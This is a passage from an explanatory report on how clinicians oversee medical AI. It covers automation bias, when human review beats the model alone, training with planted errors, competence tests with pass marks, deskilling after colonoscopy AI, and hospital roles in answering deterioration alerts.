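A gap like this can exaggerate the harm, because cases that a model gets wrong may also be hard for doctors. To separate the effect of bad advice from that of hard cases, researchers need a group that works without AI. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* reports a small trial with such a group. Doctors who saw an AI's list of possible diagnoses were correct in 84.1% of cases when the list included the right answer and 30.7% when it did not. Most of this 53-point gap reflected how hard the cases were, since doctors who never saw the list scored 72.7% and 38.6% on the same two sets of cases. When the list lacked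 the right answer, doctors who saw it scored about 8 points lower than those who did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for at most 17 percentage points of these errors, and with so few doctors, even that difference could be due to chance.

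Overall, the assistant helped doctors, raising the share of consultations in which the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. The paper lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, among its affiliations, and the doctors in the comparison group could not look anything up, so the benefit in everyday practice may be smaller.

Wrong AI advice can also make clinicians less accurate than they would be with no advice, as the biased model did in Jabbour's experiment on respiratory failure. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline. That study is separate from the one by Vinas and colleagues, though both had 223 participants.

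The most encouraging imaging result comes from endoscopists, in this case doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, they judged lesions first in a session without AI and then in another with it. They moved towards the AI's opinion whether it was right or wrong, but more strongly when it was right. For every five lesions they judged correctly alone, they judged seven correctly with the AI. Unlike the radiologists who saw a suggestion with each mammogram, the endoscopists had recorded their own opinion before seeing the AI's.

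### Evidence from working clinics

Most of this evidence comes from invented cases. A review of more than 500 studies of medical AI found that nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used data from real patients (cited in Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed*, 2026).

Automated readings of electrocardiograms, which hospitals used long before language models, provide one of the few measures of harm. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study of readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases it led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and blood clotting. They did much better than clinicians in the mammogram experiments, perhaps because a doctor can check the tracing itself in a minute or two.

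*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot called PreA with real patients. The researchers tested whether software could tell notes by doctors who had PreA's help from notes by doctors who did not, and it did little better than chance. They take this as compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. The result is reassuring but limited, because copying would leave little trace in the notes if PreA usually agreed with the doctors anyway, and the comparison does not show what doctors did when PreA was wrong.

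### Why errors get through

**Anchoring** means that a first suggestion shapes how a person interprets what comes after it. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues suggest that a diagnosis shown at the start makes doctors look for features that fit it. If the AI suggests pneumonia, the doctor may read a faint shadow at the base of the lung as pneumonia and never examine the top of the lung, where the real problem is. Doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice, but an AI often gives its answer before they have looked.

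The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have clinicians commit to an opinion before they see the AI's output, as the endoscopists did. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 clinical studies and found greater benefit when clinicians reviewed the case and the AI's output at the same time. A doctor who has already written down an opinion may be reluctant to abandon it for a correct AI suggestion.

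When AI errors are rare, clinicians get little practice at finding them and can develop learned carelessness. Dratsch and colleagues relied on a similar effect when they began with ten correct suggestions, but such a short run may matter less than they assumed. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes an experiment in which the order of right and wrong suggestions did not affect how readily physicians accepted later ones. Years of mostly correct outputs could have a stronger effect than a few minutes of them, but the experiment could not test that.

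**Workload** determines whether clinicians have time to check AI outputs. The registry entry for the Pakistani trial lists time pressure, fatigue and financial incentives that reward speed as likely causes of automation bias, but the trial did not vary any of them. People also defer more to an output when it is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The AI can also add to the workload. In the Spanish simulation, consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer.

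Clinicians often get no feedback showing that they accepted an AI error. For example, an emergency doctor might accept a wrong reading and send home a patient who gets worse a week later and goes to another hospital. The first doctor then remembers the AI as having been right. Vinas and colleagues gave physicians immediate feedback on every patient and they still did not learn, so clinicians who get late or partial feedback are unlikely to do better. Someone has to collect the outcomes and calculate the error rates for them.

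Doctors in the 2021 X-ray experiment were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones. Some of those who followed bad advice evidently had doubts, and training could teach them to act on those doubts.

### Does a reviewer improve on the model?

Keeping a person in each decision assumes that the person will correct more errors than they introduce. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) points out that this depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

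The condition is easy to state. Suppose a model is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong outputs and replaces a share *f* of the right outputs with wrong ones. Review improves accuracy only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

In the mammogram study with 2,760 decisions, radiologists overturned more of the AI's right answers than its errors. The AI was right 73% of the time. For every 100 decisions, the radiologists corrected about 8 of the AI's 27 errors and changed about 16 of its 73 right answers to wrong ones, so they were right 65% of the time. That was better than their 61% when they did not consult the AI, but worse than the AI alone.

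This condition is harder to meet when the model is more accurate. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer corrects half of the errors, review improves accuracy as long as the reviewer wrongly changes fewer than about 5.6% of the correct outputs. If the model is wrong only 2% of the time, the limit falls to about 1%. But the formula counts all errors equally, so a reviewer who prevents one death and causes ten unnecessary blood tests lowers accuracy even though care improves.

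Studies of language models have found a similar pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American physicians worked through written cases, half with GPT-4 and half with only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it, so the physicians who had access to it gained little from a tool that was better at diagnosis, at least for this kind of case.

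A review of 106 experiments across fields by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people alone in 85% of studies, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*. But on average, people with AI did slightly worse than the better of the two alone. In medicine, Liu and colleagues found that AI helps clinicians, but that the two together rarely perform as well as their combined strengths would allow. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently beat the model alone, and called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

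Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on an August 2026 *JAMA* essay by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, adding a doctor to correct its errors is likely to make care worse, because doctors tend to override algorithms even when told that the algorithms are more accurate, and because relying on AI erodes doctors' skills. They predict that autonomous AI could be ready for some clinical workflows by 2030.

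The essay's argument has weak points, several of which it concedes. Most of the evidence comes from simulated exams, and in one comparison it cites, doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A few recent studies found that doctors did as well as AI or better, and epocrates, a medical reference service, notes that the essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Two of its authors also have a financial interest, since Neal Khosla runs Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians hold that AI should support doctors' judgement, not replace it.

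Some studies do find that clinicians and AI models perform better together than either does alone. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* summarises one in which a clinician and a single language model together made more accurate diagnoses than either alone. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* describes a study by Lam and colleagues, which found that physicians' input improved AI models' answers to complex cases. Outside diagnosis, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* reports that, for texts about end-of-life care, raters preferred those drafted by a model and revised by a physician over those written by either alone.

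### Whether to keep a person in each decision

In tests with written cases, the doctor and the model read the same text, which someone has already condensed from a real or imagined patient. This removes the main advantage an overseer can have, which is information the model lacks. Such tests therefore probably underrate clinicians who examine patients, and they are not a reason to remove the bedside nurse from the decision. But people do not always use better information when they have it. The physicians whom Vinas and colleagues tested could see every recovery and still believed the labels.

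The case for reviewing each output is strong when a doctor uses a language model to help diagnose a patient in the room, because the doctor can ask another question, repeat an examination or notice that the model's summary describes someone else. The case is weaker for a narrow, high-volume task in which the reviewer can do none of this and is less accurate than the model. For such a task, a hospital might get fewer errors from a human-on-the-loop arrangement, in which staff check samples, investigate unusual cases and watch for drift. The hospital would need results from its own patients before making that change, and such evidence is still scarce. Article 14 of the AI Act, once it applies, would not forbid the arrangement as such, since it does not require overseers to approve every output.

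A hospital needs to know how many wrong AI outputs its reviewers corrected and how many correct ones they made wrong. To count either, someone has to establish what the right answer was.

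## What kind of training works, and how is competence tested?

Training can teach people about AI, help them benefit from good AI advice, or help them reject bad advice. Oversight depends most on rejecting bad advice, but there is the least evidence that training improves this. Practice on wrong outputs, with quick feedback, looks like the most promising method, though most of the evidence for it comes from outside medicine. A hospital can still test whether its own overseers catch errors by counting missed errors and needless overrides separately.

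### Knowing about AI

A doctor can do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another, so a certificate from an AI literacy course is evidence only of knowledge.

Some medical schools now add practice to lectures. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (*BMC Medical Education*, 2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard an introduction to what AI can and cannot do, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. Research on automation bias at this stage of medical training remains limited, according to the paper.

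### Doing better with good advice

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan that ran from December 2024 to May 2025. Researchers gave 60 licensed physicians AI training and then randomly assigned them to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. Both groups could use conventional resources, and each physician had 75 minutes for up to six cases. According to LUMS, the Lahore university that led the trial, the model was GPT-4o, and the training lasted 20 hours and included how to recognise AI errors.

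Among the 58 physicians who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% CI, 22.8 to 32.2). The two groups took about the same time per case.

Both groups had taken the course, so this large benefit came from access to the model. The paper's conclusion that the trial underscores a critical need for AI education goes further than the design allows, because untrained doctors might have gained just as much.

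Training may explain some or none of the difference between this result and that of the American trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians gained almost nothing from GPT-4. Without the model, the American physicians scored 74% and the Pakistani group 42.6%, so the Americans had much less room to improve. The trials also used different doctors and different versions of the model.

GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians using it, but in 31% of cases the physicians did better than the model. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, told LUMS that these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed. Contributions like these justify having an overseer. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial can't show how reliably trained doctors reject wrong advice.

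*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* also measured the benefit of consulting a model. In this trial, 68 medical students worked through three cases. Those with ChatGPT-4o put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those with traditional resources alone. Students can gain a lot from correct advice, but they may also be the least able to recognise incorrect advice.

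### Rejecting bad advice

In an earlier trial, Qazi and colleagues found that planted errors misled doctors even after 20 hours of training. They next tried changing what doctors see on the screen. In this randomized trial, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six written cases and could choose to consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

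The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical test questions, along with a rating and a coloured light for the particular case. The trial's registry entry explains how the researchers set the colour:

1. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation.
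2. The software averages the ratings.
3. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that level but short of 100%, and green only at 100%.

For example, suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. If the models rate a recommendation at 95%, 85% and 60%, the average is 80% and the light is red. A single rating of 99% is enough to prevent a green light.

Physicians who saw the reminder and the light scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the real benefit could be substantial or very small. The overall score also combines two effects that matter separately: how much better physicians became at rejecting the flawed recommendations, and whether they became less willing to accept the sound ones. The reminder and the light always appeared together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

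Qazi and colleagues call this a nudge, but the light also gave doctors new information, because it was based partly on the outputs of two other models, Claude and Gemini. Doctors may have thought harder about the cases or just followed the light. If they just followed it, they would be no better at spotting errors without it, and a wrong green light could mislead them.

The light may also work less well outside the trial. People had written the errors into the recommendations, so there was no particular reason for the three models to make the same ones. A model may rate its own mistakes highly, and so may other models trained on similar material. A hospital that wants such a light should test it on errors that its own model has made.

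Medical expertise may protect doctors from automation bias more than knowledge of AI does. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 residents (doctors in specialist training) on written breast imaging cases. Those with more radiology training were much less prone to the bias (odds ratio 0.09), though the size of the effect is very uncertain with so few participants. In the earlier mammogram experiment, experienced radiologists also resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners, though still badly.

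### Experiments that varied the training

All the doctors in the three Lahore trials had AI training, so none of the trials can show what effect the training had. A proper test would randomly assign doctors to take a course now or later, then give everyone the same cases with the same mix of right and wrong AI advice. If the course works, the doctors who have taken it should override more of the wrong advice without overriding more of the right advice.

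*Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, describes a flight simulation study in which some participants learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the automated system. They performed better than the control group. The study also found that crews were just as prone to automation bias as people working alone, so adding a second checker in a hospital may not make up for poor training.

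In another flight simulation, people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that hospitals should review whether overseers' decisions were right, including those that agreed with the model.

Teaching people about a model's weaknesses can also make them trust it too little. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested an exercise in which people used an AI system's explanations to look for its faults. The exercise was meant to stop them from following bad advice while keeping them willing to use good advice. Participants who saw the system's weaknesses early underestimated it and relied on it less. A course that shows only alarming failures could similarly lead nurses to ignore correct alerts, which also endangers patients.

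People can rely on an AI less without getting better at judging when to trust it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, or 30.5% in total. This means they rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the incorrect advice, which is only slightly better than rejecting advice at random. Different screen designs changed how often people followed the AI but did not help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

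### Practice with planted errors and feedback

People can learn how far to trust a model if they find out quickly when it was wrong. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned the correct answer after each question and adjusted their reliance to the model's accuracy within a few rounds. According to the paper, such quick, clear feedback may be unusual in real life, because people mostly ask language models about things they do not already know.

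The physicians tested by Vinas and colleagues also got immediate feedback, yet they kept believing an AI's meaningless labels. The difference may be that these physicians learned whether each patient recovered, and many patients recovered regardless of the label, while people in the question-and-answer experiment could see directly whether the advice was right. Overseers in training should therefore learn whether the AI's output was correct, as well as what happened to the patient.

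Airport screening software can give such feedback by inserting the image of a gun or knife into the X-ray of a real bag, then telling the screener at once whether they spotted it. These inserted images are seeded errors in the broad sense, because the organisation knows the right answer in advance. They also make threats appear often enough that screeners keep expecting them.

Similar practice has been recommended in medicine, but there is little direct evidence that it works. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* suggests that clinicians assess the patient before looking at the AI's advice, practise in simulations with deliberately wrong recommendations, and pause when the advice conflicts with what they see at the bedside.

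In a session built on these ideas, a nurse might work through ten archived cases, each with a deterioration score. Three of the scores are misleading, perhaps because the latest observations never reached the record. For each one, she decides whether to call for help and explains why. The trainer then shows her which scores were misleading and where she could have found the evidence. Most of the scores should be sound, so that she also practises accepting them.

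Planting errors in live clinical work is risky because someone might act on one. A hospital would need software that reveals the planted error before any order reaches the patient, and a named colleague who knows about it. Testing staff on archived cases avoids this risk, but they may be more alert when they know they are being tested.

### Losing the skill to work without AI

Overseers need to be able to do the task themselves so they can judge an output independently and take over when the system fails. The best-known evidence that AI can weaken this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer.

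*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced polyp detection software in late 2021. The software marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked with and without it. The study compares 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

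The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The confidence interval for the 6-point drop was 1.6 to 10.5 points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Stanford gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou points to possible remaining differences between the before and after patient groups, and to the small number of doctors. The study also did not report withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the instrument out, and doctors who hurry find less with or without AI. The detection rate was also low from the start, at 25.7%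 overall, compared with an American target of 35%.

The known differences between patients would have opposite effects on the detection rate. Those in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower it, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after the doctors' exposure to AI. But doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the most worrying kind, per examination as before.

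A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured skill as the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

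| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Their detection rate afterwards, 36.3%, was higher than before AI, but the difference disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors (odds ratio 1.03). The three who had found polyps least often at the start did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio after AI was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This is compatible with a modest loss, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69.

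Both results could be true. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would miss a decline in detection limited to those polyps. Such a decline would also fit the steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland. The Norwegian doctors lost the software altogether, while the Polish doctors switched between working with and without it and may have kept half-expecting the screen to show them where to look. Zhou cites a study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used this kind of software. If that habit carries over to days without AI, the problem is more about attention than lost knowledge, and may be easier to reverse.

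After the Polish study, experts called for performance monitoring and regular practice without AI, according to The Decoder. Regular practice may not be enough by itself. In the months that Budzyń and colleagues analysed after the software arrived, doctors did 734 examinations with AI and 648 without. If AI caused the decline, it did so even though doctors were still doing almost half their examinations unaided. A hospital should therefore measure how well doctors perform without AI and show them the results.

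### A competence test with 100 cases

How often an overseer agrees with the model is a poor measure of competence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of ways to measure reliance on AI, points out that people can do well with an accurate system just by complying with it.

In a hypothetical test, two reviewers each check the same 100 outputs, 20 of which are wrong. Neither knows how many are wrong.

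| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 16 of 20 (80%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Right outputs overridden | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) |
| Agreement with the model | 76% | 92% |
| Final answers that are right, if each reviewer replaces every wrong output they catch with the right answer | 88% | 84% |

A manager who looked only at agreement would prefer B, who let 14 of the 20 errors through.

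A might catch more errors just by being more suspicious. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to react. It converts each rate into a position on the normal curve, written *z*, and takes the difference:

*d′* = *z*(share of wrong outputs overridden) − *z*(share of right outputs overridden)

Someone who overrides at random scores 0. A scores 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12, and B scores −0.52 − (−1.96) = 1.44. The overall figures from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* give a score of about 0.3. So A is more willing to override than B and better at spotting errors. If B became as willing to override as A without getting better at spotting errors, the theory predicts that B would catch about 14 of the 20 errors and wrongly override about 14 of the 80 right outputs. Urging B to be more sceptical would help, but B also needs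 practice in spotting errors.

Twenty errors are too few for a precise result. A caught 16 of 20, so A's true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%, while B caught 6 of 20, which gives a range of about 15% to 52%. The test is enough to distinguish A from B, but not A from a colleague who catches 70% of errors. If A caught 80 of 100 errors over several tests, A's range would narrow to about 71% to 87%.

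The better choice of reviewer also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose it is wrong only 2% of the time and both reviewers keep the same rates. In 1,000 outputs with 20 errors, A would catch 16 and needlessly override 98 right outputs, while B would catch 6 and needlessly override about 25. A would therefore catch ten more errors but make about 73 more needless overrides, which is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about seven times as much harm as a needless override. A is clearly the better choice if an override means a second look at a scan, but B may be better if it means withholding treatment. Both would probably override less often when errors are this rare, so the hospital should also check their performance in everyday work.

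### Finding out why someone missed an error

A reviewer can miss an error because the AI changed their correct opinion or because they never knew the right answer. Testers can tell these apart by recording the reviewer's own answer before showing the AI's. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures reliance this way, counting only the cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's. Among these cases, over-reliance is the share of wrong AI answers that the person switches to, and under-reliance is the share of right ones that the person does not switch to.

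If A had written down the correct diagnosis in three of the four cases where A missed the AI's error, and then abandoned it, A would need practice in standing by a well-founded judgement. If A had started with the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in all four, A would need more medical teaching, and a lecture on automation bias would not help. Writing an answer first may change how people respond to the AI, so the test should include some cases that show the output straight away, as the real screen does.

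The wrong outputs used in the test should resemble the mistakes the hospital's own model makes. For a language model, these would include missing facts as well as invented ones. For a deterioration score, they would include scores for patients outside the intended use and scores based on old data. People who did not build the test should agree on the correct answers beforehand. Reviewers should have about as much time per case as they get on a normal shift.

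### Setting a pass mark

A pass mark has to limit both missed errors and overrides of correct outputs, because a reviewer who overrides everything will catch all 20 errors. The hospital might require a reviewer to catch at least 16 of the 20 wrong outputs and override no more than 8 of the 80 right ones. Reviewer A would barely pass. These numbers are only an illustration.

Luck also affects who passes. If the errors are equally hard to spot, the chances of catching at least 16 are as follows:

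| Share of errors the reviewer catches in the long run | Chance of catching at least 16 of 20 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

More than a third of reviewers who really catch 80% of errors would fail. Retakes create the opposite problem, because a reviewer who catches only 70% has about a 56% chance of passing at least once in three attempts without improving. After a narrow failure, it is fairer and safer to give the reviewer practice and a new set of cases, then judge the combined results.

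Some errors are so dangerous that a high total score should not make up for missing them. A reviewer who catches 19 of 20 errors but misses a tenfold overdose should practise on that kind of error before working alone. The hospital should decide which errors count as critical before anyone takes the test, to avoid arguments afterwards.

### When to test again

Nobody yet knows how long the effects of this training last. The doctors in the Lahore trials assessed their cases in sessions of about 75 minutes, so the trials cannot show how they would have done six months later. An annual test is a reasonable starting point, but the hospital should test more often if scores drop from one test to the next.

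Planting errors regularly would give earlier warning. If a reviewer was given one planted error a week and caught 42 of 52 in a year, the plausible range for their true detection rate would be about 68% to 89%, narrower than a single test with 20 errors can provide. A supervisor could also see whether misses were becoming more frequent. Medicine manufacturers have a similar task in monitoring their operators under GMP.

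A model update can make earlier training misleading, even if the screen looks the same. A nurse used to the frequent false alarms of version 1 of the Epic sepsis model could respond too slowly to alerts from the more accurate version 2. An update can also remove errors that staff know how to spot and introduce others they have never seen.

How much retraining staff need depends on what has changed. The hospital's technical specialist should run the new version on recent local cases before release and compare its errors with those of the old one. A sensible policy could then look like this:

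| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Update with the same intended use and a similar pattern of errors | Short briefing, with a few examples |
| Update that produces new kinds of error | Practice on those errors and a new test before staff oversee the model alone |
| New threshold or wording of alerts | Briefing on how many alerts to expect and how many will be true |
| Use on a new ward or patient group | Local testing of the model first, then training with patients from that group |
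| Overseer returns after a long absence | Test with current outputs, plus some cases without AI |
| Overseer misses a critical error or several seeded errors | Review of the cause, targeted practice and a new test |

If an update arrives before staff have trained on it, the hospital should keep the old version running or have qualified colleagues check the new one's outputs. When the vendor installs updates automatically, the contract needs to guarantee enough notice to arrange either option.

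## What must each clinical role be trained to do?

Several people oversee a clinical model, and they need different skills. A nurse who receives a deterioration alert has minutes to judge one patient. An executive decided months earlier whether anyone would be free to answer that alert at night. Following one alert from screen to outcome shows what each person has to do and where oversight can fail.

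### One alert from start to finish

DeepCARS, a deep learning model used in Korean hospitals, scores a ward patient's risk of cardiac arrest from 0 to 100 based on heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature. When a patient's score reaches the threshold of 91 at Pusan National University Hospital, an automated text goes to the responsible doctor and the ward's nurse station at the same time, and the hospital expects the doctor to assess the patient (Jang, Yoo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients*).

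In an invented example with the same kind of alert, a 70-year-old man on a surgical ward reaches a score of 93 two days after a bowel operation.

| Time | What should happen | What could break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | The alert reaches the nurse and the doctor. Ward policy names the nurse as first responder. | Nobody has a named duty to respond, so each leaves it to the other. |
| 02:14 | The nurse goes to the patient, confirms his identity and repeats the four vital signs. She also checks what the score leaves out, such as his oxygen level, alertness and abdomen. | She has too many patients and looks only at the screen. |
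| 02:20 | He is drowsy and breathing fast, and his abdomen is hard. She accepts the alert as a reason to act. | After a night of false alarms, she assumes this is another. |
| 02:22 | She phones the doctor, gives her findings before the score, and asks him to come within 15 minutes. | The doctor is in the operating theatre, and she may not call anyone else. |
| 02:37 | He has not come, so she calls the rapid response team on her own authority. | The team does not work at night. |
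| 02:50 | The team suspects a leak where the surgeon joined the bowel, starts treatment and calls the surgeon. | No theatre or intensive care bed is free. |

Afterwards, the nurse records when the alert appeared, when she saw the patient, what she found, whom she called and when they came. The doctor adds the diagnosis and the plan.

Suppose instead that the man is comfortable, his repeated measurements are normal, and someone typed his breathing rate as 32 rather than 12. The nurse overrides the alert, corrects the entry and sets a time to check him again. She also writes down her reason, because an override can mean a bad alert, a tired nurse or a sensible exception. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* (2026) points out that when alerts are this frequent, only a review by the institution can establish what overrides mean.

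A nurse who sees one wrong score has reason to disregard it. If several patients' scores have stayed the same all night despite new measurements, the nurse should warn her colleagues, return to the ward's manual early warning chart and phone the on-call informatics staff. The clinical safety lead can then suspend the system for the whole hospital.

### Where real alerts stall

When two people get the same text, each may assume the other will respond. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, a 2025 study of monitor alarms, almost every participant felt that the whole team shared responsibility for alarms, though most thought it probably fell to the nurse. One doctor described alarms that keep beeping while the nurse is away because everyone else assumes they are someone else's responsibility.

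*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 35,627 ward admissions during 2023 at Inha University Hospital, also in Korea. The hospital set its DeepCARS threshold at 95 and let staff decide whether to act on alerts. Of the 2,906 admissions that triggered an alert, staff reassessed or treated 48.4% within 24 hours. The rapid response team worked from 07:00 to 18:00 on weekdays, about a third of the week.

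Patients whose alerts led to action had fewer cardiac arrests on the ward (1.06% against 2.07%) and fewer deaths in hospital (1.70% against 2.74%) than patients whose alerts did not. When staff acted 20 to 24 hours after the alert, bad outcomes were ten times as common as when they acted within four hours. These figures fit the view that speed matters but don't prove it, because Park and colleagues grouped patients by whether staff responded rather than assigning them at random. A patient who collapsed before anyone could respond might count as a bad outcome in the group without a response. Some of the authors work for VUNO, which makes the software.

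The trial's reported rates imply about 46 cardiac arrests among patients with an alert and about 23 among those without one, so roughly a third of the arrests happened to patients who never had an alert. DeepCARS also fills in a missing measurement with the last recorded value, so a score can be based on old data. Inha trained all its healthcare staff and emphasized the link between high scores and cardiac arrest. Staff also needed to learn, just as thoroughly, that a low score cannot rule out an arrest.

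Not every alert needs treatment. At Pusan, doctors responded actively to 58.9% of 830 patients with high scores, by consulting a specialist, moving the patient to intensive care or deciding with the patient or family to forgo life support. They only observed the rest, who died far less often (9.7% against 34.8% in the paper's abstract, but 1.8% against 38.2% in its results). Jang and colleagues credit clinical judgement, since doctors could take account of frailty and dementia, information the software lacked. That is plausible, but the difference in death rates overstates the doctors' skill, because the active group included patients who had agreed to forgo life support, 65.5% of whom died. The hospital was also short of doctors after a mass resignation, so some patients may have been only observed because there were too few staff.

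A randomised trial of CONCERN, a system that analyses nurses' record-keeping, provides better evidence that alerts can save lives. NEJM Journal Watch reports in-hospital mortality of 0.55% on units with the system and 0.95% on units without it, across 74 units and about 60,000 admissions. According to Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, unanticipated transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%. Some of the extra transfers may have been the intended response to alerts, but a hospital with no spare intensive care beds could not expect the same result.

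### Six roles and how to train them

The exercises in this table are suggestions. They apply the method that looks most promising so far, practice on wrong outputs with quick feedback.

| Role | Decision | Typical error | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing doctor | Whether to start, change or withhold treatment | Treating an alert as a diagnosis | Write a diagnosis and plan for archived alerts, then see the later test results |
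| Radiologist or pathologist | Whether to sign the report on this image or slide | Stopping the search at the area the AI marked | Read cases in which the AI marks one real abnormality and misses another |
| Nurse who receives alerts | Whether to call for help now | Confusing a predicted risk with a present condition | Examine a simulated patient, then persuade a reluctant doctor to come |
| Hospital pharmacist | Whose medicines to review first | Treating a low rank as clearance | Find the dangerous prescriptions near the bottom of a ranked list |
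| Clinical safety or informatics lead | Whether to restrict or suspend a system | Watching the model's accuracy but not what staff do with it | Respond to a simulated fault with incomplete information |
| Executive who approves deployment | Whether to approve, and on what conditions | Buying alerts without paying for anyone to answer them | Staff the response to a week of expected alerts |

**The prescribing doctor** has to work out why the patient is getting worse, because a deterioration score does not show the cause. A fast heart rate may come from bleeding, infection, pain or a missed dose of a regular medicine, and the right treatment for one can harm a patient with another. In the exercise, the doctor should also name the finding that would change the plan. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (2024) suggests that early warning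 scores are most useful when the diagnosis or outlook is uncertain and the wrong choice could hurt the patient. The archived cases should therefore include some in which the alert adds nothing, such as a patient whom the intensive care team is already treating.

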